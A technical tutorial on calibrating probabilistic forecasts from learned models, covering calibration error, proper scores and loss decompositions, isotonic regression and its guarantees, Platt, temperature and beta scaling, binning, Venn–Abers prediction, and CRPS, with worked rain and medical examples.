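# Calibrating probabilistic forecasts from learned models: isotonic regression, calibration metrics and their limits for decisions

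## What a calibrated forecast is, and how forecasts are scored

A probabilistic forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event whose outcome nobody knows yet, such as rain tomorrow, a tumour in a biopsy or a loan that goes unpaid. Calibration lets people take these numbers at face value. If a weather service is calibrated, it rains on 60% of the days to which the service gives a 60% chance of rain. The idea developed in meteorology, where the older literature also used the words "reliability" and "validity" (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025, *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*). Machine learning adopted it because models trained on data also output probabilities, which are often systematically off.

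A systematic error can be corrected afterwards. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares dozens of correction methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing a model with a dataset, describes the usual set-up. A model f receives information X about a case and outputs f(X), the probability that an event happens. The outcome Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster trains f, freezes it, and runs it on new cases that were not used in training but whose outcomes, called held-out labels, are known. By comparing f(X) with these labels, the forecaster learns a correction g, a function that turns one probability into another, and then issues g(f(X)) instead of f(X). This is called recalibration. Because g needs only the model's output, the method works on any model, including one whose inner workings are secret. Isotonic regression,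 for example, chooses g from all the functions that never decrease.

A third set of cases, the test data, is used to judge the result, because g has adapted to chance patterns in the held-out labels and would look better on them than on new cases. Fitting g to the training data instead of the held-out set is worse, because f has already adapted to those outcomes. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) warn in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that doing this makes calibration look better than it is.

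### Perfect calibration and the calibration curve

A model is perfectly calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

The formula requires that, for every value p the model outputs, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases that receive that forecast.

Calibration is a condition on groups of cases that received the same forecast. Two calibrated weather models can therefore give different chances of rain for tomorrow, such as 60% and 30%. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that this is not a contradiction, because each forecast describes how often it rains over a different set of days.

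Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give a small example of a miscalibrated forecast. A model forecasts a 0.4 chance of rain on half the days and a 0.6 chance on the other half. It rains on 20% of the 0.4 days and on 80% of the 0.6 days. The average forecast and the overall frequency of rain are both 0.5, so the model is right on average. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call this property global balance, and it is much weaker than calibration. The model is still miscalibrated at both values, because its forecasts are too close to 0.5. Anyone with a long enough record of forecasts and outcomes would work out the correction, which is g(0.4) = 0.2 and g(0.6) = 0.8.

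The calibration curve, c(p) = E[Y | f(X) = p], gives the true frequency of the event for each forecast value p. For a perfectly calibrated model it lies on the diagonal c(p) = p. In the rain example it consists of two points, one below the diagonal at 0.4 and one above it at 0.6. The curve can't be observed directly, so people draw a reliability diagram, which *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes as a plot of the estimated conditional probability against the forecast.

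In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau made the same comparison in a table. He sorted 85 rain forecasts into five classes and set the observed frequency of rain beside each. When the forecast was between 0.80 and 1.00, it rained half the time. At least at the top of the scale, these forecasts were too high, which is the opposite fault to that of the model above. Brier advised forecasters to adjust the scale, which is recalibration by hand.

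Most models output a different number for nearly every case, so there is no group of identical forecasts whose outcomes can be averaged. The traditional remedy is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and treat the forecasts in each bin as one group. The resulting diagram then depends on how the bins are chosen. In *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021) plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the summer of 2016 with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and got three drastically different diagrams from the same forecasts.

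### Expected calibration error

The most common way to reduce the calibration curve to one number is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average absolute gap between the curve and the diagonal:

ECE = E | E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |.

ECE averages the gap over cases, so more frequent forecast values get more weight. In the rain example, the gap is 0.2 at both forecast values, so ECE = ½ · |0.2 − 0.4| + ½ · |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.2. ECE is zero exactly when the model is perfectly calibrated.

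That is the exact definition. What people compute is a binned version, which *Achieving well-informed decision-making in drug discovery* gives alongside it:

binned ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | ȳ_b − p̄_b |,

where the sum runs over the bins b, n_b is the number of cases in the bin, N is the total number, ȳ_b is the observed frequency of the event in the bin and p̄_b is the average forecast there. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which reported that neural networks for image and document classification were badly calibrated, used 15 bins, and 15 has stuck. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* still uses 15, though with an equal number of cases in each bin, because equal widths would leave some bins empty when one class is rare.

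Binned ECE can differ greatly from exact ECE. With three equal bins, the rain model's forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 both fall in the middle bin. The average forecast and the frequency of rain there are both 0.5, so the two errors cancel and the binned ECE is 0. With two bins, the forecasts fall in separate bins and the binned ECE is 0.2, which matches the exact value. Using many narrow bins prevents such cancellation but leaves fewer cases in each. Whether the exact ECE can be estimated from a finite sample is a harder question.

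### Proper scores

ECE measures calibration and nothing else. To judge a forecast as a whole, forecasters use a score: a penalty that depends on the forecast p and on the outcome y, averaged over many cases. The two standard choices for a yes-or-no event are

Brier score: (p − y)²

log loss: −log p if the event happens, −log(1 − p) if it does not.

Brier's original score added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ranged from 0 to 2 and was twice the modern value. Weather forecasters judged by a badly designed score had learned to forecast whatever would earn a good mark, even when they expected something else. Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this.

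A score with that virtue is proper: a forecaster who believes that the event has probability q minimises the expected penalty by reporting q. If q is the only report that achieves the minimum, the score is strictly proper. According to Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, the word goes back to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the event has probability q, the expected penalty for reporting p is

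q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q. The same calculation splits log loss into the entropy of q and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and p, which measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero only when p = q.

Some plausible scores fail this test. The absolute error |p − y|, for example, can reward overconfident forecasts. If the chance of rain is 0.8, an honest forecast of 0.8 has an expected penalty of 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.32, while a forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.2.

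The Brier score and log loss differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. A forecast of 0 for an event that happens has a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log loss. For this reason, Berta and colleagues rank recalibration methods in their benchmark by the Brier score.

When the rain model forecasts 0.4, it rains with frequency 0.2, so the average Brier penalty on those days is 0.2 · (0.4 − 1)² + 0.8 · (0.4 − 0)² = 0.072 + 0.128 = 0.20. By symmetry, the penalty on the 0.6 days is also 0.20. Applying the correction g changes the forecasts to 0.2 and 0.8, and the penalty falls to 0.2 · 0.8² + 0.8 · 0.2² = 0.16. This reduction of 0.04 is the square of 0.2, the amount by which g moves each forecast. Log loss (with natural logarithms) falls from 0.592 to 0.500.

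### Splitting the loss

What makes up the 0.16 that remains? Three quantities are in play for each case: the forecast f; the true frequency c among all cases with that forecast; and the true probability q for a case with exactly these features X. For the Brier score, the expected loss splits into

E(f − Y)² = E(f − c)² + E(c − q)² + E[q(1 − q)].

The identity holds because the cross terms average to zero. This follows from the fact that outcomes average to q among cases with the same features, and q averages to c among cases with the same forecast. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove the corresponding identity for every proper score.

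The term E(f − c)² is the calibration loss, which is 0.04 for the original rain model. E(c − q)² is the grouping loss, the variance of the true individual probabilities among cases that receive the same forecast. E[q(1 − q)] is the irreducible loss, the randomness that remains even when q is known. The sum of the grouping and irreducible losses is the refinement loss, which measures how poorly the forecast separates cases with different outcomes.

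Suppose the rain model ignores the season. Half of the days with a forecast of 0.4 are spring days with a true chance of rain of 0.1, and half are autumn days with a true chance of 0.3. The days with a forecast of 0.6 divide in the same way into true chances of 0.7 and 0.9. The frequencies in the example are unchanged. The grouping loss is 0.1² = 0.01, and the irreducible loss is the average of 0.09 and 0.21, or 0.15. Adding the calibration loss of 0.04 gives the Brier score of 0.20. If the true chance were instead exactly 0.2 on every 0.4 day and 0.8 on every 0.6 day, the grouping loss would be 0 and the irreducible loss 0.16. A record of forecasts and outcomes would look the same in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which one holds. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) make the same point about scores in general, noting that a model with a Brier score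 of 0.15 may be as good as any model could be, or it may be poor.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues also give an example where the difference would matter to a patient. A calibrated model assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of people, 60% of whom have cancer. But the group may consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do, so the forecast is too low for the first and too high for the second. Measuring this error directly would require the true probability q for each person, which is unknown. They therefore estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss by dividing cases with the same forecast into regions of similar features and checking whether the outcome frequencies differ.

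"Irreducible" also depends on the features X that the model receives. Adding a barometer reading might separate some of those days with a probability of 0.3 into days with a probability of 0.1 and days with a probability of 0.5, in which case some of the apparent randomness was due to missing information.

Recalibration can reduce only the calibration loss. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that this loss is exactly the amount by which the best possible g would lower the expected loss, and that the refinement loss is what remains. No function of the rain model's output can have an expected loss below 0.16. Getting lower takes a different model, such as one that also uses the season as an input. A badly chosen g can increase the refinement loss if it gives the same value to cases that f had told apart. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits DeGroot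 and Fienberg with showing in 1983 that the division into calibration and refinement applies to proper scores in general.

### The base-rate forecaster

In the extreme case, g ignores its input. It rains on half of all days in the example, so if g maps every forecast to 0.5, all days fall into one group whose forecast matches how often it rains. The forecast is then perfectly calibrated, even though it doesn't distinguish between days.

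| Forecast | ECE | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.592 |
| Corrected: 0.2 or 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
| Base rate: always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |

The base-rate forecast has a lower ECE than the original model and the same ECE as the corrected one, but it ranks last on both proper scores. This is a serious weakness in ECE as a target, since anyone can get a low value by ignoring the model and always forecasting the base rate. In practice the base rate has to come from past data, so the calibration will be slightly off, but Berta and colleagues still call forecasting the base rate the easiest way to recalibrate any classifier.

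Meteorologists call the base-rate forecast climatology and use it as a baseline for judging other forecasts. Brier recommended it to forecasters with no skill. In Brier's table of ten actual forecasts, it rained three times, so a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42 on the original scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. Gneiting and Raftery say a forecaster should aim for the greatest possible sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness means how concentrated the forecasts are, which for a yes-or-no event is how close they come to 0 or 1. The same aim applies to forecasts of a quantity such as temperature, where each forecast is a whole distribution and there are several kinds of calibration.

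### How far each kind of evidence reaches

A proven result applies wherever its assumptions hold. The split of the expected loss requires almost no assumptions, but the error bands that Dimitriadis and colleagues derive for reliability diagrams assume that the cases are independent or at least exchangeable (their order carries no information). Successive days of weather may violate that assumption. A benchmark ranks methods on its own data and by its own metric. *CalArena*, for example, covers tabular and image data, uses fixed settings for each method and excludes language models. An observation of forecasts in use, such as Brier's 85 rain forecasts, is evidence about those forecasters in that place and period, and applying it to another setting requires a separate argument.

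## How isotonic regression recalibrates, and what has been proved about it

Isotonic regression takes as its correction g the non-decreasing function that comes closest to the held-out labels in squared error. Sort the n held-out cases by the model's score, from lowest to highest, and write y₁, …, yₙ for their labels. The fitted values r₁, …, rₙ solve

minimise Σ (yᵢ − rᵢ)² subject to r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ.

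The sum is n times the Brier score of the new forecasts, so the fit has the lowest Brier score of any non-decreasing correction on these cases. Zadrozny and Elkan proposed the method for classifiers in 2002 as an alternative to fixed bins and fitted curves.

Restricting the fit to non-decreasing functions assumes that cases with higher scores have, on average, a higher chance of the event. The method uses only the order of the scores, so it also works on scores that are not probabilities. It has no settings to tune. Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), who use the method to price insurance in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, cite an old theorem showing that the fit that minimises squared error also minimises every other Bregman loss, a large family that includes log loss.

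### Pooling adjacent violators

The standard way to compute the fit is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which Ayer and colleagues published in 1955. It begins with rᵢ = yᵢ, a perfect fit whose values are usually out of order. Going from the lowest score to the highest, it merges any value that exceeds the next one with its neighbour, and gives every case in the merged block the average of the block's labels. If that average is lower than the value of the block to the left, those two blocks merge as well. Here are eight held-out cases and the result:

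| Score | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted value | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The first two labels, 0 and 1, are in order. The third is 0, which is below the 1 before it, so cases 2 and 3 merge into a block with value 1/2. The fourth label is also 0, below 1/2, so it joins the block and the value drops to 1/3. That is above the 0 on the left, so merging stops. The fifth label, 1, is in order, but the sixth is 0, so cases 5 and 6 form a block with value 1/2. The last two labels are both 1 and stay as they are.

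On these eight cases, the Brier score falls from 0.200 to 0.146 and log loss from 0.567 to 0.412. With so few labels, some of this improvement is due to chance.

There is also an explicit formula for each fitted value. Write ȳ(k, l) for the average label of cases k to l. Then

rᵢ = min over l ≥ i of [ max over k ≤ i of ȳ(k, l) ].

For the third case, l = 4 gives averages of 1/4, 1/3 and 0 for k = 1, 2 and 3, and the largest is 1/3. Every other choice of l gives a larger maximum, so r₃ = 1/3, as in the table. The formula is useful in proofs but slow to compute, whereas the pooling algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to n once the scores are sorted.

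The fit also has a geometric description, which makes several of the proofs easier to follow. If we plot the number of positive labels so far against the number of cases so far, the path in the example runs from (0, 0) to (8, 4). A string stretched tightly underneath the path, from one end to the other, bends at (1, 0), (4, 1) and (6, 2). The slopes of its four straight pieces are the fitted values 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1.

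Before fitting, Wüthrich and Ziegel replace the labels of cases that have the same score with the average of those labels. When a new case has a score between two held-out scores, one can give it the fitted value of the nearer score or, as they suggest for prediction, the average of the two fitted values.

### Calibration on the data used for fitting

Isotonic forecasts are perfectly calibrated on the cases used for fitting, meaning that each fitted value equals the average label of the cases that receive it. If the cases given some value b had a different average label, b could move slightly towards that average. All other fitted values are some distance from b, so a small enough move would preserve the order and reduce the squared error. This is impossible because the fit already has the smallest squared error that the order allows.

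This property is easy to achieve. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions*, prove that a procedure is calibrated in this sense if and only if it divides the cases into bins and outputs the average label in each bin. Regression trees do this, and so does the base-rate forecast, which has a single bin. An isotonic fit has zero ECE on the held-out labels used to fit it, even if the correction works poorly on new cases.

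Suppose someone acts whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold p, with a loss of p for each false alarm and 1 − p for each missed event. These losses make p the right threshold for anyone who trusts the forecast. Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017) prove in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* that, for every p, the total loss on the fitting data is no higher with the isotonic forecasts than with the original scores.

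In the example with p = 0.25, the original scores lead to action on the last six cases. Three of these are false alarms, and the event in case 2 is missed, so the total cost is 3 · 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.5. The isotonic forecasts lead to action on the last seven cases, with the same three false alarms and no missed event, so the total cost is 0.75. With p = 0.5, the total cost is 1.0 for both sets of forecasts.

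The proof looks at the cases where the two sets of forecasts lead to different actions, which form a run between the points where each set crosses p. Suppose that the isotonic forecasts are above p on this run and the original scores are not. The run begins where a block begins, so the string touches the path there. The path never goes below the string, so the share of positive labels in the run is at least the average slope of the string along it, which is more than p. Acting on the run therefore costs less than not acting. If the original scores are above p on the run and the isotonic forecasts are not, the same argument works in reverse.

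### Forecasts of 0 and 1, and lost rankings

The fit in the example gives the lowest case a forecast of 0 and the two highest cases a forecast of 1. One or two labels are too little evidence for such certainty. A forecast of 0 appears whenever the case with the lowest score has the label 0, and a forecast of 1 whenever the case with the highest score has the label 1, so both are common for a model with any skill. Berta, Bach and Jordan (2023) warn in *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* that the log loss becomes infinite if a new case given one of these forecasts has the opposite label.

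They deal with this by using Laplace smoothing, which in its simplest form adds one imaginary positive and one imaginary negative case to each block before averaging. In the example, the four fitted values would change from 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 to 1/3, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/4. The smoothed values are no longer exactly calibrated on the fitting data. Smoothing can also put blocks out of order, because it shifts the values of small blocks more than those of large blocks.

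The values next to 0 and 1 can be almost as unreliable when the event is rare. In *Reliably Calibrated Isotonic Regression*, Nyberg and Klami (2021) took 200,000 visitors to an online shop, 4.8% of whom bought something, and fitted isotonic regression to two thirds of them. For each of the 45 blocks in the fit, they computed a 95% credible interval, a range that contains the true frequency with 95% probability if all frequencies were equally likely beforehand. The widest spanned more than 0.8, even with over 130,000 labels, because very few cases fell in the blocks with high forecasts, which hold the customers a shop most wants to identify. By the same calculation, the top block in the eight-case example, with two positive labels out of two, has an interval from 0.37 to 1. These intervals probably understate the uncertainty because the calculation treats the blocks as fixed, although the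 algorithm used the labels to choose them.

Nyberg and Klami address this by repeatedly merging the least certain block with a neighbour until every interval is narrower than a limit the user chooses. With limits between 0.1 and 0.3, the squared error on their test data rose by less than 0.03%, so the unreliable blocks had contributed very little to accuracy.

Pooling also creates ties. In the example, the cases that the original model scored 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45 all get a forecast of 1/3. On the fitting data, pooling does not worsen the overall ranking as measured by the AUC, the share of pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the positive case has the higher score, with ties counting half. In the example, the AUC rises from 12 of 16 pairs to 13.5 of 16, because the algorithm merges cases only where the labels run against the order of the scores. Berta and colleagues prove in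 their 2023 paper that isotonic regression never lowers the AUC on the fitting data. Their proof uses the ROC curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold and has the AUC as the area beneath it. The ROC curve of the isotonic fit is the convex hull of the original curve, so the area cannot shrink.

A tie raises the refinement loss on new cases if the model had ranked the pooled cases correctly and the labels departed from that ranking only by chance.

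### How many values the fit can take

No method can guarantee exact calibration on new cases without knowing the data's distribution, a result that Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel credit to Gupta and colleagues (2020). The calibration error can still shrink as the number of labels grows. The rate depends on the number of distinct fitted values, because each value is an average of labels and needs enough of them to be accurate.

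For outcomes measured on a continuous scale, the number of distinct values can be as high as n, because labels that happen to be in increasing order need no pooling at all. With labels of 0 and 1 it is much smaller. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, proved that the largest possible number is

3 / (4π²)^(1/3) · n^(2/3) ≈ 0.88 n^(2/3),

apart from a remainder that grows more slowly. For n = 10,000 this is about 409. An earlier bound, from 2023, was 3n^(2/3), or about 1,390.

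The proof works by counting fractions. A block of b cases with a positive labels has the value a/b, and different blocks must have different values. The number of values from n labels is largest when the blocks are as small as possible, so each fraction should be in lowest terms. Blocks of one case give 0 and 1. Blocks of two add only 1/2, blocks of three add 1/3 and 2/3, and blocks of four add 1/4 and 3/4, since 2/4 equals 1/2. These seven values use 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 18 labels, and no set of 18 labels can produce more. The eight-case example has four values, which is also the maximum for eight labels.

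There are about 3K²/π² fractions in lowest terms with denominators up to K, and one block for each uses about 2K³/π² labels in total. Setting the second expression equal to n and solving for K gives the formula above. Rossellini and colleagues also construct label sequences that reach the maximum, so nobody can improve the constant.

Ordinary data should produce far fewer values, since these worst-case sequences are very regular. Based on simulations, Rossellini and colleagues expect the number of values to grow on the order of n^(1/3) when cases are drawn independently from one distribution, so 10,000 labels would produce tens of values instead of hundreds. Noise also lowers the number, which Wüthrich and Ziegel prove for outcomes equal to an increasing mean plus random noise. In a simulation with 100 such outcomes, the number of blocks fell from 46 to 13 when the noise became ten times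 as large.

### Guarantees for new cases

The limit on the number of values leads to a bound on the ECE. If new cases take the value of one of the fitted blocks, then

ECE = Σ P(block) · | average held-out label in the block − true frequency in the block |,

where P(block) is the chance that a new case falls into the block. A block with probability P contains roughly nP held-out labels, so its average is off by something like 1/√(nP), and its term in the sum is about √(P/n). With k blocks, the sum is largest when they are all equally likely, and it is then about √(k/n). Since k is at most 0.88 n^(2/3), the ECE is at most of order n^(−1/6). The full bound has an additional factor of √(log n), because the algorithm chooses the blocks by looking at the labels and the proof therefore has to control the error on all possible intervals of scores at once.

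Rossellini and colleagues published this result in July 2026, settling the open problem of whether the ECE of isotonic regression goes to zero for every distribution of scores and binary outcomes. The only requirement is that the held-out cases and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution. In 2023, van der Laan and colleagues had shown that the ECE shrinks at the faster rate n^(−1/3), assuming that the true calibration curve has bounded variation, meaning that its ups and downs add up to a finite total.

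A rate of n^(−1/6) is very slow because halving the bound takes 64 times as many labels. The constants are also large. At 95% confidence, the bound in the proof falls below 1, the highest possible ECE, only with more than 1.5 billion labels. The theorem therefore shows that the error approaches zero as the number of labels grows, but it has no practical use as a guarantee for any particular dataset. Rossellini and colleagues think the true rate is better, partly because the worst-case number of blocks is very unlikely.

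A weaker measure allows a stronger guarantee. Cutoff calibration error is the largest total bias of the forecasts over any interval of forecast values. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove that after isotonic regression on n labels, with probability at least 1 − δ,

cutoff calibration error ≤ (30 + 2√(2 ln(2/δ))) / √n.

For 95% confidence, δ = 0.05 and the numerator is 35.4. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05, n must be at least (35.4 / 0.05)², or about 500,000. With 10,000 labels the guaranteed limit is 0.35, and with fewer than about 1,250 it is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. The constant 30 comes from general inequalities that cover every possible distribution, so the actual error is probably much smaller in most applications. Still, a guarantee from this formula alone requires far more labels than most projects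 have.

The rate is faster because g never decreases, so the new cases whose corrected forecasts lie in a given interval have original scores that also lie in an interval. It is therefore enough to show that the sample frequencies are close to the true ones for all intervals of scores simultaneously, which holds at the rate 1/√n. The result does not depend on the number of blocks, and it also covers outcomes between 0 and 1. Gao and colleagues had already studied nearly the same measure in 2017. They proved that the isotonic fit, which minimises squared error among non-decreasing corrections, also minimises the largest gap between total labels and total forecasts over any run of consecutive held-out cases.

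### When the true calibration curve falls

Neither guarantee assumes that the true calibration curve is non-decreasing, even though isotonic regression can only output a non-decreasing function. Suppose a model outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, and the event happens in 30%, 70% and 50% of these cases, respectively. A non-decreasing function can't reproduce the drop from 70% to 50%, so with unlimited data the algorithm pools the two upper groups and gives both a forecast of 0.6. This forecast is calibrated because the event happens in 60% of the pooled cases.

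The correction loses some refinement because the corrected forecasts no longer separate cases with a true frequency of 0.7 from cases with a frequency of 0.5, as the model's original scores did. In the Brier score, the correction removes a calibration loss of 0.047 but adds 0.007 to the refinement loss. A correction allowed to decrease as well as increase with the score could have avoided the added refinement loss.

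Gao and colleagues describe what happens as the number of cases grows, whether or not the true calibration curve is increasing. The path of cumulative positive labels against cases approaches a smooth curve, and the string under the path approaches the string under that smooth curve. If the calibration curve is increasing, the string coincides with the smooth curve, and isotonic regression eventually recovers the calibration curve. Wherever the calibration curve decreases, the string runs straight beneath the smooth curve and the fit is flat. If a model ranked all cases backwards, isotonic regression would eventually put them in a single block and forecast the base rate for every case.

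Whether this is a defect depends on what causes the drop. Rossellini and colleagues (2025) argue that a decreasing correction may well result from overfitting, and that a real drop is a fault in the original model and should be fixed there. That seems reasonable when one can retrain the model, but it is less help to someone who only has access to its outputs.

### Platt scaling and related curves

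The main alternative to isotonic regression is to fit a smooth curve with a few parameters. Platt scaling, which Platt introduced in 1999 for support vector machines (classifiers whose scores are not probabilities), uses the logistic curve

g(s) = σ(as + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The forecaster chooses a and b to minimise log loss on the held-out labels. Before fitting, Platt moved the labels slightly away from 0 and 1 to improve results on small samples. With four positive and four negative cases, for example, the labels become 5/6 and 1/6.

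The logistic shape is exactly right if the scores of positive cases and of negative cases are each normally distributed, with the same variance. Scores that are already probabilities can't be normally distributed, because they lie between 0 and 1. Platt scaling also can't leave such scores unchanged, since no choice of a and b gives g(s) = s, so it makes an already calibrated model worse. Applying the logistic curve to the log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), instead of to s makes g(s) = s possible.

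Temperature scaling does that with a single parameter T:

g(p) = σ( ln(p / (1 − p)) / T ).

Temperature scaling moves forecasts towards 0.5 when T is above 1 and away from 0.5 when T is below 1. The rain model in the previous section needs T = 0.29, which changes its forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.8. A forecast of 0.5 stays at 0.5 whatever T is, so temperature scaling can't correct a model whose forecasts are all too high.

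Beta calibration, which Kull, Silva Filho and Flach proposed in 2017, has three parameters:

g(p) = σ( a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c ), with a and b above 0.

Beta calibration assumes that the scores within each class follow beta distributions, which lie between 0 and 1. In practice it is a logistic regression with two inputs, ln p and −ln(1 − p), as *Non-Parametric Calibration of Probabilistic Regression* (2018) explains. If a and b are the coefficients of these inputs and c is the intercept, *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) lists two special cases. Setting a = b gives Platt scaling of the log-odds, and also setting c = 0 gives temperature scaling with T = 1/a. Beta calibration can also produce curves that are steep at the ends and flat in the middle, the reverse of the logistic shape. The survey *Classifier Calibration* nevertheless recommends considering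 a non-parametric method, such as isotonic regression, if the original model is severely miscalibrated and needs a complicated correction.

All these curves are strictly increasing, so they preserve the model's ranking and create no ties. They also have very few parameters, which helps when labels are scarce, but the true calibration curve may not have any of these forms.

Rossellini and colleagues (2025) prove that Platt scaling can leave a forecast miscalibrated even with unlimited data. In their counterexample, a model outputs 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 equally often, and the true frequencies at these four values don't lie on a logistic curve. Platt scaling fits a logistic curve with only two parameters, so even the best fit has a distance from calibration above zero. This distance is the smallest average change to the forecast that would make it perfectly calibrated.

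Suppose a model outputs 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 equally often, and the event happens 20% of the time at the two lower values and 80% of the time at the two upper ones. The logistic curve with the lowest expected log loss turns the four forecasts into 0.15, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.85. Their average matches the overall event rate, but the ECE is 0.12, and more data would not reduce it. Isotonic regression would converge to the true rates of 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8.

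Rossellini and colleagues suggest a safeguard for people who prefer Platt scaling on small samples. After fitting the logistic curve, the user estimates its cutoff calibration error on the same held-out labels and, if the estimate exceeds a chosen tolerance, predicts the base rate for every case instead. This procedure satisfies the same kind of bound as isotonic regression, with the tolerance added. But predicting the base rate discards all the model's information about individual cases. Falling back on isotonic regression would keep most of that information and has its own guarantee.

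No comparable safeguard can work for the ECE. A theorem on the limits of finite samples shows that no method with strictly increasing output can have an assumption-free guarantee on the ECE. Isotonic regression is exempt only because its output is a step function, so the n^(−1/6) bound doesn't cover software that joins the blocks with sloping lines.

### Methods based on bins and blocks

Histogram binning is older than isotonic calibration and simpler. The forecaster fixes the bins in advance and sets

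g(p) = ȳ_b for every p in bin b,

where ȳ_b is the share of positive labels in the bin. The forecasts are calibrated on the fitting data for the reason given above, but the result depends on the bins. For the eight cases in the example, two equal bins give forecasts of 1/4 and 3/4 and a Brier score of 0.188, compared with 0.146 for isotonic regression. Four equal bins give 1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1. The Brier score is then 0.125, which looks better, but cases with scores below 0.25 now get a higher forecast than cases with scores between 0.25 and 0.5. With two labels in each bin, this reversal is almost certainly noise.

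Isotonic regression rules out such reversals and sets the bin boundaries from the data. Berta and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difference with a logistic regression on forest cover data. When they let a binning method without the monotonicity constraint keep adding bins, log loss on the test data eventually rose. Isotonic regression stopped adding bins at about the point where the test loss was lowest. This is one dataset, but the constraint limits how closely the fit can follow chance patterns in any dataset.

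Centred isotonic regression, a method from dose-response studies, removes most of the ties. It starts from the ordinary isotonic fit and replaces each block with a single point, whose position s̄ₖ is the average score in the block and whose height is the fitted value rₖ. It then joins neighbouring points with straight lines:

g(s) = rₖ + (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ) · (s − s̄ₖ) / (s̄ₖ₊₁ − s̄ₖ) for s between s̄ₖ and s̄ₖ₊₁.

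In the example, the three cases that shared the value 1/3 now get 0.19, 0.31 and 0.41, in the order of their original scores. The forecasts are no longer exactly calibrated on the fitting data, and the ECE guarantee no longer applies because the function slopes.

Venn–Abers prediction, which Vovk and Petej developed in 2014, forecasts a pair of probabilities instead of a single one. For a new case with score s, it runs isotonic regression twice on the held-out data plus the new case, first labelling the new case 0 and then labelling it 1. The fitted values at s are the pair, p₀ and p₁. If a ninth case with a score of 0.50 joins the eight in the example, the label 0 puts it in a block with cases 2 to 4 and gives p₀ = 1/4. The label 1 puts it in a block with cases 5 and 6 and gives p₁ = 2/3. The gap is wide because there are only eight held-out cases, and it narrows as the held-out set grows.

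The number computed with the new case's true label is exactly calibrated, even in small samples. With that label included, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, provided they are exchangeable. The isotonic fit to all n + 1 cases is calibrated on those cases, so it is calibrated for the new one. But nobody knows which of the two numbers to use until the outcome is known. A common compromise for users who need one probability is p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), which is 0.47 in the example, but the exact guarantee does not apply to it. Gavrilopoulos and Ziegel have extended the idea to real-valued outcomes, such as the size of an insurance claim, where they report an interval that contains a calibrated forecast of the average with a chosen probability.

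## Recalibrating whole distributions, and the kinds of calibration they can have

An insurer that sets money aside for claims needs a forecast distribution, which gives a probability for every possible amount, rather than just the average claim or the chance of one event. Forecasters usually write the distribution as a function F, where F(y) is the forecast probability that the outcome Y is at most y. If F(10) = 0.9 for tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres, the forecast gives a 90% chance of at most 10 mm, and 10 mm is its 90% quantile.

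F contains a yes-or-no forecast for every threshold z, namely the probability of the event Y ≤ z. Adding up the Brier scores of all these forecasts gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard proper score for distributions:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS has the same unit as the outcome. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, it equals the absolute error.

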